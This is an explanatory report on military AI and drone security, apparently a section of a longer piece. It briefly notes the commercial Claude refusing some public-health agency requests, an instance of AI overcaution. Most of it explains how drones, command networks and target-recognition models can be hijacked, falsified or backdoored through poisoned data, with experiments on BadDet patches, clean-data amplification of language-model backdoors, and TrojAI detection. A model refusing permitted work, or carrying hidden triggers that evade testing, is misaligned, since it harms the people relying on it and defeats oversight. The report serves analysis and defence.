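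Other reports describe a trap for Russian troops, who reprogramme Ukrainian drones that jamming has brought down. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* reports their complaint that some of these drones carry malware that damages the computer's USB port and can reveal the operator's position. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes*, a summary of an article in that magazine, adds that the malware can hijack a drone once the Russians reuse it. The evidence is a video on social media. If the story is true, a Russian crew could lose control of a reused drone, and Ukrainian forces could then find the crew. Neither outlet describes such a drone striking its Russian operators.

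No confirmed public case goes further than this. That is some evidence that it hasn't happened, because there have been very many opportunities. Russia had launched more than 85,000 Shaheds at Ukraine by early April 2026, according to figures reproduced by the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve, and both armies use large numbers of smaller drones. Either side would also gain from publishing a video of an enemy drone attacking its own crew. But an army with a reliable method might keep it secret to stop the enemy from fixing the flaw, and a unit hit by its own drone might never learn why.

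There are practical reasons to expect few cases of hacked drones being turned against their own side. To take over a radio-controlled drone, an attacker has to get past any encryption, send commands in the right format and overpower the real operator's signal. To aim it, the attacker usually needs the video feed as well. By then a small drone may have only minutes of battery left, and its owners may be several kilometres away. Jamming it or shooting it down removes the immediate threat with much less effort. An attacker who does take control also has a reason to land the drone intact, so that it can be studied.

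### Infected drones that attack their own ground station

An attacker might use a drone to reach the computers that control it, instead of overpowering the drone's radio link. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk on this by the security researcher Nick Aleks. Aleks examined MAVLink, a set of rules for the messages that drones and ground stations exchange. The widely used open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot rely on it, as do some commercial and military drones.

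A ground station has to accept messages from its drones, such as their position, battery level and mission status. If an attacker infects one drone, it can send malicious messages to the station over a trusted connection. A flaw in how the station processes those messages could then let the attacker into the station, and from there into other drones. Aleks also considered attacks that go directly from an infected drone to others in its group.

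Encryption alone would not prevent this, because the infected drone holds valid keys. The station would have to treat every message as potentially harmful, even one from the right aircraft, and limit the requests one drone could send to another.

Such an attack would come closer to mass control than seizing drones one at a time, since one ground station may command many of them. But the attacker would first have to infect a drone through its firmware, through a supplier, or by capturing one that its owner later recovered. The attack would also work only if both the station and the drones had flaws it could exploit. Laskov describes research into vulnerabilities and does not mention such an attack in the war.

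### Drones without a radio link

Both armies have responded to jamming by removing the radio link, which is also the connection a hijacker would try to seize. The simplest method is the fibre-optic drone, which unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it. Commands and camera images travel along the fibre as light, so an enemy transmitter cannot jam them or add false commands.

Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, says fibre is cheap to fit to an ordinary drone (*In northern Ukraine, it was boy vs. Russian drone. The boy won*, RUSI). But the fibre can tangle or break as the drone drags it across the countryside, so units often send two or three drones on a mission. Anyone who infected the operator's computer or tampered with the drone's firmware before take-off could also still send commands through the fibre.

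Drones with onboard guidance do not need a continuous connection. In the more limited form, an operator picks a target over the radio and the drone flies the last stretch by itself. Footage discussed in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* shows a Ukrainian drone of this type losing its signal several times during the flight. Russian forces had reportedly intercepted this video from the drone's camera, but jamming the link at the end of the flight would not have stopped the attack.

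The Hornet can also choose its target. In June, Kuzyakin said the drone could "ignore" Russian electronic warfare because it navigates by optical odometry (Lenta.ru, *Стало известно об «игнорировании» американскими БПЛА российских средств РЭБ*, 2026). Optical odometry compares successive camera images of the ground to work out how far and in what direction the drone has moved. Spoofing cannot affect it, but small errors add up, as they do with inertial sensors.

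Even so, some Hornets have a link. Kuzyakin said in October that Ukraine uses their Starlink terminals to watch the drones at work. If a terminal only sends pictures, an intruder could at most watch or block them. If it also accepts new targets or a command to abort, an intruder could try to forge those instructions, though getting into an encrypted satellite connection is much harder than jamming a local radio.

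### The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone flew towards propane tanks at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It hit a wall before reaching them, and the explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Several experts told The New York Times that the drone was experimental and that its software, not a human commander, had made the final decision to strike. Yildirim (2026) relays their assessment in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* and writes that this could be the first reported case of its kind in the war. Russia has not publicly acknowledged it.

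In the debris, Ukrainian officials found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer powerful enough to run an image recognition model. The drone could therefore have chosen a target using its onboard computer, but an operator might instead have selected the tanks and left only the final approach to the software.

There is better evidence of full autonomy in a Russian drone called the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found that they had enough computing power to recognise targets but lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control them. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes from this and from the drones' behaviour in combat that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system.

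If the experts are right about Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine could not have saved the three people by imitating the operator's commands, because the drone did not depend on them. Russia may not have been able to call it off either. There is no sign that interference sent the drone into the wall, so the deaths are not an example of hard damage. But they show that a weapon nobody can hijack may still hit people who were not its target.

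An autonomous drone still depends on its camera, so decoys, smoke or altered markings can mislead its software without any access to its computer. CSIS reports that V2U drones use visual markings to coordinate in groups. An enemy who copied the markings might be able to confuse a group, although nobody is known to have done so.

The drone's other weak points come before takeoff, when someone has to load its maps, routes and target list, usually from a computer that may be on a network. The attack on the "1001" terminals showed that hackers can reach this sort of equipment through the server that updates it.

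Attackers could also compromise drones through their suppliers. More than half of the AI-related components that CSIS identified in Russian drones came from US companies, mostly ordinary commercial electronics. Nvidia does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia and says it cannot track its products after sale, so the one in Zaporizhzhia probably passed through resellers. Any of them could have tampered with it, and a Russian factory that buys from resellers may have no reliable way to check.

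## Security flaws in the US Army's new command network

The attackers who broke into Russia's "1001" project reached a server that updated the equipment of many drone service centres. An army's command network would be a more valuable target, because whole divisions use it to decide where to shoot. In September 2025 an Army official rated the prototype of the US Army's new network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a "very high risk".

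### One picture for a whole division

Army officials have long complained that their drones, air defences and vehicles cannot easily exchange data, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. NGC2 collects this data and shows commanders and soldiers the same picture of the battlefield. It has more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, for tasks such as planning, radio communication, drone operations and tracking units, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Soldiers carry tablets that display friendly forces, vehicles and buildings in real time. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Army also wants to use the system to control radars and fire artillery.

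In July 2025 the Army awarded $100 million to a team led by Anduril, an American maker of drones and military software, to build a prototype. Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* lists the other members as Microsoft, the data analysis software company Palantir and four smaller companies. The team worked mainly with the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado, while Lockheed Martin led a parallel effort for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii.

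Someone who can alter the network's shared picture can mislead every unit that relies on it, while someone who takes over a drone controls only one warhead. Suppose an infantry company is holding a village, and an intruder moves its symbol two kilometres to the west. An officer planning an artillery strike on the village checks for friendly troops nearby, sees none and approves it. The intruder has caused physical damage without taking control of a gun. In 2003 one Patriot crew acted on a false symbol, but on this network a false symbol could appear on hundreds of screens.

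The deception would be hard to keep up, though it would only have to last until the guns fired. The company's tablets would keep sending its true position, so the intruder would have to block or overwrite each report. The soldiers might also notice that their symbol was in the wrong place, unless the intruder could show them a different picture from the one the artillery saw. A drone crew watching the village might recognise the troops.

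Faster firing is a real advantage against an enemy who shoots back, but it leaves less time for someone to question the map. On 30 September 2025, Anduril published an article about an exercise in which soldiers fired 26 live missions with howitzers. Crews using its software worked beside others using the old method. Anduril wrote that the team using the old method struggled with delays while the other fired "digitally in seconds".

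### What the memo of 5 September 2025 found

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed the internal memo on NGC2. Breaking Defense, a military news site, obtained it and first reported it in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Chiulli wrote that "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" left the system open to insiders, outside attackers and leaks. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) lists the individual findings.

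The first flaw was that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job. Secure systems normally give each person access only to what they need, so a stolen password exposes only a small part of the system. On the NGC2 prototype, an intruder with a supply clerk's account could have seen what the division's planners saw, including units' positions and upcoming movements, which would be enough for an enemy to aim artillery at them.

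Chiulli wrote that any user could "access and misuse" classified information, but it is unclear from the published extracts whether an ordinary user could also change it. If so, an intruder with only a stolen login might have been able to enter false positions for friendly units. Otherwise, the intruder would have needed a second flaw to do this.

The prototype also kept no record of what users did. After an intrusion, a log shows which account moved a symbol and when, so defenders can undo the change and close the account. In the tests GAO reviewed, some operators had logs of the intrusion but failed to read them, while NGC2's operators would have had no logs at all. After a friendly fire incident, investigators could not have told a clerk's typing error from an enemy's deliberate change.

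The third finding was that NGC2 was running third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws. Three others were still under review, each with more than 200 flaws that needed assessment. These numbers are not comparable because the 25 flaws already had a severity rating, while the longer lists probably mixed serious flaws with harmless ones and false alarms, as code scan results usually do.

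An attacker needs only one usable flaw. If it lets the attacker run commands inside a mapping application, for example, the attacker can do whatever that application has permission to do. If the application can write positions into the shared data, the attacker could enter false ones, which would reach all the other applications, including well-secured ones. A flaw in the least secure of the 60 vendors' programs could therefore endanger a unit that had never opened that program.

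Chiulli considered these problems together and judged that the Army should treat NGC2 as a very high risk because of the likelihood of an enemy gaining "persistent undetectable access". A flawed application could have let an intruder in, the open access would have let them move around, and the missing logs would have hidden their traces. The rating was a judgement about missing protections, and none of the published extracts describes an actual intruder or a test in which someone altered a unit's position.

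### The replies, and what was repaired

Anduril told Reuters that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the company had already dealt with the concerns as a normal part of development. A Palantir spokesperson said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." That is compatible with the memo, because the flaws it counted were in third-party applications, but it does not address the findings on access and logging, which concerned NGC2 as a whole.

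Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing risks. Collins (2025) quotes him in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, but the headline goes further than his statement. The day after the article appeared, Garciga told Reuters that one application still had some vulnerabilities and that the Army had fixed many of the other problems within days or weeks.

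Neither the Army nor the companies listed the repairs, so it is unclear when the prototype got individual access limits and a log of users' actions. Garciga's claim that the process worked has some merit, because the Army found these flaws less than two months after announcing the award, whereas GAO's red teams often found theirs late in a weapon's development. But Chiulli had also criticised the process, writing of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight. Fixing one batch of applications does not solve that problem if new ones are still added in the same way.

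### One data layer for both divisions

The Army has since committed much more heavily to Anduril, awarding it a ten-year enterprise contract worth up to $20 billion in March 2026. The contract is meant to bring purchases of Anduril's commercial technology under one agreement (U.S. Army, 2026), so the $20 billion is a limit covering many products, not the price of NGC2.

On 22 June the Army chose Anduril to lead NGC2's common data layer, the software its applications use to exchange data. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Anduril's Lattice and Palantir's Foundry together carry data between the front and the cloud. Raft helps with the registries of data and services. Lockheed Martin will keep adapting applications for the 25th Infantry Division, but they will run on Anduril's layer. Anduril hoped to finish installing the layer in the division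 by the end of the year.

With one data layer, the two divisions can exchange information more easily, and the Army has one set of core software to secure instead of two. But once both divisions rely on Lattice, a weakness in it could let an attacker into both, and into any others that adopt it later. Before June, such a weakness would have mainly affected the 4th Infantry Division.

Army officials described their security checks to reporters during the 2026 Project Convergence, an annual technology test at Fort Irwin in California. Every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and security teams keep scanning it afterwards. Army Cyber Command has assessed NGC2's defences alongside the exercises over the past year and passes its findings to the developers. These checks address the memo's third finding. Army leaders also told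 Axios that security had shaped the platform "from the beginning". That claim is hard to reconcile with the unassessed applications that Chiulli found on it.

During recent testing, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically cut it off while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. This is a clear improvement on a prototype that could not show what its users were doing. But it also gives an attacker a new way to cause soft damage, because someone who could make a healthy application behave suspiciously might get the Army's own defences to switch it off during a battle.

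Axios reported that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 because of connection problems. Others were still learning to use the tablets and kept maps on whiteboards, which are slow but cannot be changed by an intruder. Axios gave no flaw counts or test results that would allow a comparison with 2025. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called the system "ready but not done". The Army has asked for $4 billion for NGC2 in fiscal year 2027.

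### Could a supplier disable or alter military AI?

Even a careful army has to trust the companies that write its software. An enemy who broke into one of NGC2's vendors could add harmful code to a genuine update, and so could a disloyal employee. A vendor might also interfere as a matter of company policy. In 2026 the Pentagon accused an AI supplier of posing this last danger, and the lawsuits that followed revealed how companies deliver and replace AI models on classified networks.

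The supplier was Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies have used its language model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth insisted that no company should have a veto over the military. Anthropic refused on 26 February, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not deal with what AI makes possible in mass surveillance. In early March, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

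In a four-page memo setting out the Pentagon's reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. In a court filing quoted by The News, the government said the company might do this if it felt its "red lines" were being crossed. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

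In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had no "back door or remote kill switch". It said it could not see what the military asked Claude, and that its restrictions existed only in the contract, so it could not enforce them technically. It also argued that a company planning sabotage would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept its place in the supply chain. That is a good argument against a secret plot, but a weaker one against the Pentagon's worry that Anthropic might decide to interfere later, in a dispute over a particular operation.

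### Who controls a model on a classified network

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined the technical evidence, which came mainly from Anthropic's head of public sector business and which the government did not rebut. A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, and using the model does not change them. Once Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot open, alter or shut down that copy. Nor can it patch the model like ordinary software. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement model, and the government decides whether to install it.

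| Stage | Who is in control | What the supplier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic | Shape what the model answers or refuses and, in principle, hide unwanted behaviour in it |
| Testing before use | The Pentagon and the cloud companies | Respond to feedback, without running or supervising the tests |
| Use on a classified network | The Pentagon and its contractors | Nothing remotely; engineers with a security clearance could work on the system only if the Pentagon let them in |
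| Replacement | Anthropic trains the new model, and the Pentagon approves it | The same as in training |

SpaceX could cut off Russian troops because their Starlink terminals had to connect to its network. Anthropic cannot cut off access to the military's Claude in the same way, because it runs on computers that the government or its contractors control. In Anthropic's ordinary commercial service, safeguards can detect and sometimes block requests as they arrive. The military version has a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

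The government changed its argument as this evidence came out. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A second declaration a week later omitted this claim and covered only the risk in new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the danger was a "poisoned" update.

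This narrower claim is technically sound. A supplier can influence a model before delivery, and Anthropic accepts this in its own brief. A milder case occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to solve the problem, and Lin found no sign that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously. But if a model refused a commander's request during a battle, the immediate effect would be the same whatever the supplier had intended.

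Testing reduces the danger, but it is uncertain by how much. The Pentagon can try a new model on realistic tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. These tests would probably catch a model that openly refuses too much. Behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances is much harder to find, as later experiments with hidden backdoors show. Lin noted that the government's record did not explain why its tests would be insufficient. She also observed that many other suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. The government, she noted, conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

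### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic. The law before her court concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no reasonable basis for suspecting Anthropic would do so. She thought the stated reasons were probably a pretext, partly because Michael had written to Amodei the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it.

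The federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the designation under the other law and ruled for the Pentagon, two to one, on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority did not question Anthropic's intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It answered the company's point about a kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version, and that the military cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the refused contract term, not the company's views on regulation.

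The judges had pressed the same point in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Henderson dissented in September, arguing that the law covers deception and subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing restrictions the government dislikes.

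The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law she applied, and neither court found that Anthropic had altered or disabled a model in military use. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list it as still open in November.

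Hegseth's order let the military keep using Claude for up to six months. That weakens the Pentagon's case for urgency, and Anthropic argued that nobody would keep a suspected saboteur's product in critical systems for that long. But the Pentagon may have needed the time because it could not replace Claude quickly. That would support its worry about dependence, since a supplier could then disrupt operations by honestly withdrawing its product, without any tampering.

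### Updates to NGC2

The question of updates is more pressing for NGC2, the Army's new network, although the dispute did not concern it. A language model changes only when someone installs a whole new version, whereas NGC2 continuously receives updates and security patches from dozens of companies. In October 2025 Garciga said that the Palantir cloud service that NGC2 relies on might soon get a "continuous authority to operate", which would let the Army deploy updates faster. In February 2026 the Pentagon's network agency authorised a version of this service for use on hardware near the front, according to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir earns DISA authorization for PFCS Forward*.

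Fast updates close known flaws before an enemy can use them. They also leave testers less time to check each one, and a sabotaged update would quickly reach every unit through the same channel. The Army's scans can detect known kinds of flaw, and its monitoring can flag an application that behaves strangely. Neither would reliably catch a change that made the software show friendly units slightly out of position on the map, because the program would look normal and run as usual. A unit could still discover the error by reporting its position over a separate radio, if someone compared that report with the map before the guns fired.

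## Target-recognition models with hidden backdoors

An attacker could sabotage an update to the Army's network so that a map shows friendly units in the wrong place, or sabotage a recognition model so that it mislabels them in the weapon's own camera image. One way to sabotage the model is to plant a backdoor, either through the training pictures or in the finished model. A pattern called the trigger then sets it off. Researchers can easily plant backdoors in small laboratory models, but they had much less success with pictures of military vehicles. There is no publicly confirmed case in combat.

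### How a model learns, and how it learns a backdoor

A recognition model turns the pixels of an image into a score for each possible label, such as "tank", "truck" or "car". It does this with a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a model can have millions. During training, a program feeds in a picture of a tank, compares the scores with the label a person gave the picture, and adjusts the weights slightly so that "tank" will score higher next time. After many rounds with thousands of pictures, the model usually labels new pictures correctly too.

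Nobody specifies which parts of a picture the model should use. If every tank in the training pictures stands on snow, the model may learn to link snow with tanks, because this reduces errors just as well as recognising a turret does.

An attacker can create such a link on purpose. Suppose someone adds a small yellow square to some pictures of trucks and changes their labels to "tank". Training then strengthens the weights that connect the square with "tank". These weights have little effect on pictures without the square, so the model otherwise works normally. The attacker can also leave the labels correct and alter only the images, which is harder for a person to spot but also harder to do effectively. Someone with access to the finished model can change the weights directly.

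Armed forces are exposed to backdoors because they rarely have enough labelled images of their own. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, observe that military developers are adopting the civilian practice of starting from public datasets and pretrained models. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, describe how an attacker could upload a poisoned dataset to a popular hosting site, imitate the site of a genuine dataset, or bribe a data-labelling company.

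### A model that passes its test

Testers measure a backdoored model by its clean accuracy and its attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of images without the trigger that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of images from outside the attacker's chosen class that the model assigns to that class when the trigger is added.

Suppose an army tests two models, one clean and one backdoored, on 1,000 images of friendly vehicles. Each makes 30 errors, so both have a clean accuracy of 97 per cent. The testers then add the trigger to the same images, and the backdoored model labels 950 of them as hostile, which is an attack success rate of 95 per cent.

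An ordinary acceptance test includes only the first of these measurements, because the testers do not know that there is a trigger or what it looks like. Even if five of the 1,000 images contained it, the errors would rise only from 30 to about 35, which could easily be chance. Testers also cannot try every possible trigger, since even a ten-by-ten square of black or white pixels allows about 10³⁰ patterns.

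A wrong label does not by itself make a weapon fire. The trigger also has to be on a friendly vehicle, so the attacker must either get it there or choose a marking that the vehicles already carry. An existing marking would probably also appear in the test pictures and reveal the backdoor. The ideal trigger for an attacker would therefore be a marking that the army adopts only after the test.

The camera must also capture the trigger clearly despite distance, mud and a bad angle, and the backdoor must survive any later retraining. The weapon must be searching an area with friendly vehicles, and the rest of its system must act on the label. A second sensor, an IFF reply or a limit on where the weapon may attack could prevent the strike, and the crew of a remotely controlled drone might recognise their own side's truck on the screen. If five such conditions each held half the time, independently,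 the chance of a strike would be 0.95 × 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. But every copy of the weapon would probably run the same model, giving the attacker many attempts.

An enemy could much more easily put the trigger on its own tanks, so that the model labels them as civilian cars or overlooks them. It can paint its own vehicles whenever it likes, and it doesn't have to get past any safeguards, because a weapon that finds no target does not fire.

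### How much data an attacker has to poison

On simple images, poisoning 5 per cent of the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, used two standard collections of small greyscale pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes. They put a white square in the corner of 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the training pictures and gave these pictures a false label. With three common types of classifier, the attack success rate was between 96.7 and 100 per cent in every case. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, and often by less than one.

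For comparison, they also gave random wrong labels to some pictures without adding a trigger. This did more visible harm. With a fifth of the labels wrong, one classifier lost 7 points of accuracy on the digits. An ordinary test is therefore more likely to reveal careless labelling than a backdoor.

These classifiers are far simpler than anything a weapon would use, and each of their pictures shows one centred object on a plain background. A drone's model has to find several vehicles in a cluttered scene, draw a box around each one, and label it.

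### AutoDetect: poisoned pictures of military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to plant a backdoor in models that do this harder job. They could not find a suitable public dataset, so they collected 1,456 images from the internet. The images show 2,438 vehicles in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks.

They then adapted an existing attack called BadDet. They digitally added a colourful square patch, 10 to 50 pixels wide, to the top left corner of some training images and relabelled the vehicles in them as "military truck". They trained two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detection models, on these images. The F1 score in the table combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of vehicles that it labels correctly. A perfect score is 100. Each range covers nine patch sizes.

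| Share of images poisoned | Model | F1 score on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | YOLOv3 | 94.2 | – |
| None | YOLOv10 | 94.9 | – |
| 20% | YOLOv10 | 87.9 to 92.2 | 5.2% to 10.0% |
| 30% | YOLOv3 | 77.4 to 86.0 | 17.3% to 28.9% |
| 30% | YOLOv10 | 79.9 to 86.1 | 17.3% to 39.4% |
| 40% | YOLOv3 | 62.0 to 75.1 | 35.0% to 52.2% |
| 40% | YOLOv10 | 64.6 to 76.7 | 37.1% to 49.5% |

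The attack worked about half the time at best, and only when the researchers poisoned 40 per cent of the images. At that level, the model did its ordinary job so badly that its owner would almost certainly have noticed. An attacker who poisoned only 20 per cent would have attracted less attention but succeeded at most one time in ten.

Even these success rates may overstate how well the backdoors worked. The models also mislabelled many vehicles as military trucks when there was no patch, often at a similar or higher rate. Liezenga and colleagues therefore suspect that the false training labels caused most of the errors and the patch caused few. If so, the models had mostly learned to label vehicles as trucks too often, rather than to respond to the patch as a backdoor would require.

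The same attack had worked better on civilian pictures, where its inventors reported success rates of 48.5 and 75.7 per cent on two large public datasets with 30 per cent poisoned. The small size of the military dataset may explain part of the difference. That dataset also consists mostly of pictures taken from the ground, whereas a drone's camera points down, so the result is a weak guide to what an attacker could do to a real weapon.

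The researchers also built a detector, called AutoDetect, that searches a dataset for patches before anyone trains a model on it. Its main part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes more accurately than strange patches. AutoDetect measures the error in each small area of the image and flags the image if the largest error is unusually high.

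On the military images, AutoDetect scored 0.941 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one poisoned and one clean image picked at random, it would rate the poisoned one as more suspicious 94 per cent of the time. The best rival method tested on these images scored 0.902 and was much slower.

Even an accurate detector leaves a lot of checking to do when poisoned images are rare. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of poisoned images and 95 per cent of clean ones, and 1,000 images in a set of 100,000 are poisoned. It will catch 950 of them but also flag 4,950 clean images. People could check these 5,900 images by hand, which is far less work than checking all 100,000, but the 50 poisoned images the detector missed would remain in the set.

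AutoDetect also barely detected patches of 10 or 15 pixels. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches matter, but their own results give some reason for concern. At 30 per cent poisoning, the 10-pixel patch had the highest attack success rate, 39.4 per cent.

The researchers consider some textbook attacks unrealistic in military settings. Many require the attacker to add faint noise to the images while the model is in use, which would mean breaking into a well-protected camera or its connection to the computer. Others make the model fail on a whole class of objects even without a trigger, which thorough testing would reveal. A printed patch is more plausible because the attacker only has to attach it to something the camera will see. But the researchers added their patches by computer, so they do not know whether a printed one on a real truck would have the same effect.

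### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

An army that distrusts a public dataset might mix it with its own carefully checked pictures to dilute any poisoned data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that this can make a backdoor stronger.

One of their experiments trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. The training data included 500 poisoned pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7". It also included pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with correct labels and no patch. When the researchers put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the model called 9.8 per cent of them a 7. They then added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch and trained again. This time, the model called 60.5 per cent of the patched pictures a 7. Without the patch, it made this mistake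 at most 0.3 per cent of the time.

A control experiment ruled out the simplest explanation, that more data of any kind would have this effect. When the researchers instead added the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the rate fell to 6.2 per cent.

In the poisoned data, every picture with the false label "7" contains both a low digit and a patch, so the model could link the label to either one. Clean pictures of the same low digits rule out the digits as the reason for the label. The model therefore links the label to the patch, and then also reacts to the patch on other digits.

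A similar effect appeared in language models. The researchers had a model that answered only in German write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model, trained on these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that a normal model had written for other users, the second model answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time, although the training data contained no German words.

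The researchers offer a simple formula for how much of the hidden behaviour the model picks up:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is the similarity between them, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/31.3, or about 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 very similar clean examples raises L to 76 per cent, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3 per cent. The constants were chosen to suit the purpose, so the closeness of 76 per cent to the measured 72 per cent proves little, but the formula does show why similarity matters.

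If models for recognising vehicles behave in the same way, an attacker could poison only pictures of jeeps and trucks. The backdoor might have little effect on ambulances until the army added its own clean pictures of jeeps and trucks. A security team that tested the suspect dataset on its own would therefore underestimate the danger.

That is still a conjecture. The digit classifier was tiny, the language models were small, and the researchers made the poisoned data themselves. Earlier studies mostly found that clean data weakened a poison or made no difference. Clarke and colleagues cite work by Souly and colleagues, who planted backdoors in language models of very different sizes with about 250 poisoned documents, however much clean text they added. In such cases the attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples, whatever percentage of the data they make up.

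### TrojAI: searching a finished model

A buyer often receives only the finished model, as the Pentagon did with Claude, and cannot inspect the training data. In 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American spy agencies, started TrojAI, a programme that concentrated on such cases. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, using "trojan" to mean a backdoor.

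The test teams planted backdoors in models for classifying images, detecting objects, processing text and choosing actions in simulated environments, as well as in cybersecurity models and large language models. Competing research teams then wrote programs to tell the altered models from the clean ones, using two main methods. The organisers tested these programs on data they had kept secret.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model on any images. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has comparable models for reference. It does much worse on large models because the traces of a backdoor are hard to find among so many weights.

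Trigger inversion is an attempt to reconstruct the trigger. Typically, a program searches for the smallest change that makes the model give almost any image a particular label. If it takes large changes to make an ordinary model label trucks as tanks, but only a small square to make the suspect model do so, the square may be the trigger or something close to it. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger, but it takes a lot of computing power.

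Both methods struggled with unfamiliar models. A detector that worked on image recognition often failed on text, and the teams had to rework it substantially for each new field. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models, because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and nobody can search all the possibilities. The models in small drones are easier to check because they mostly recognise objects in images and have to fit on a small computer.

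The teams also found triggers that nobody had planted, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may rely on the grass to recognize them, and an attacker who discovers this shortcut can exploit it like a backdoor. Natural trojans make sabotage harder to prove, since a pattern that reliably causes the wrong label could come from an attack or from poorly chosen training pictures.

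### Removing a backdoor

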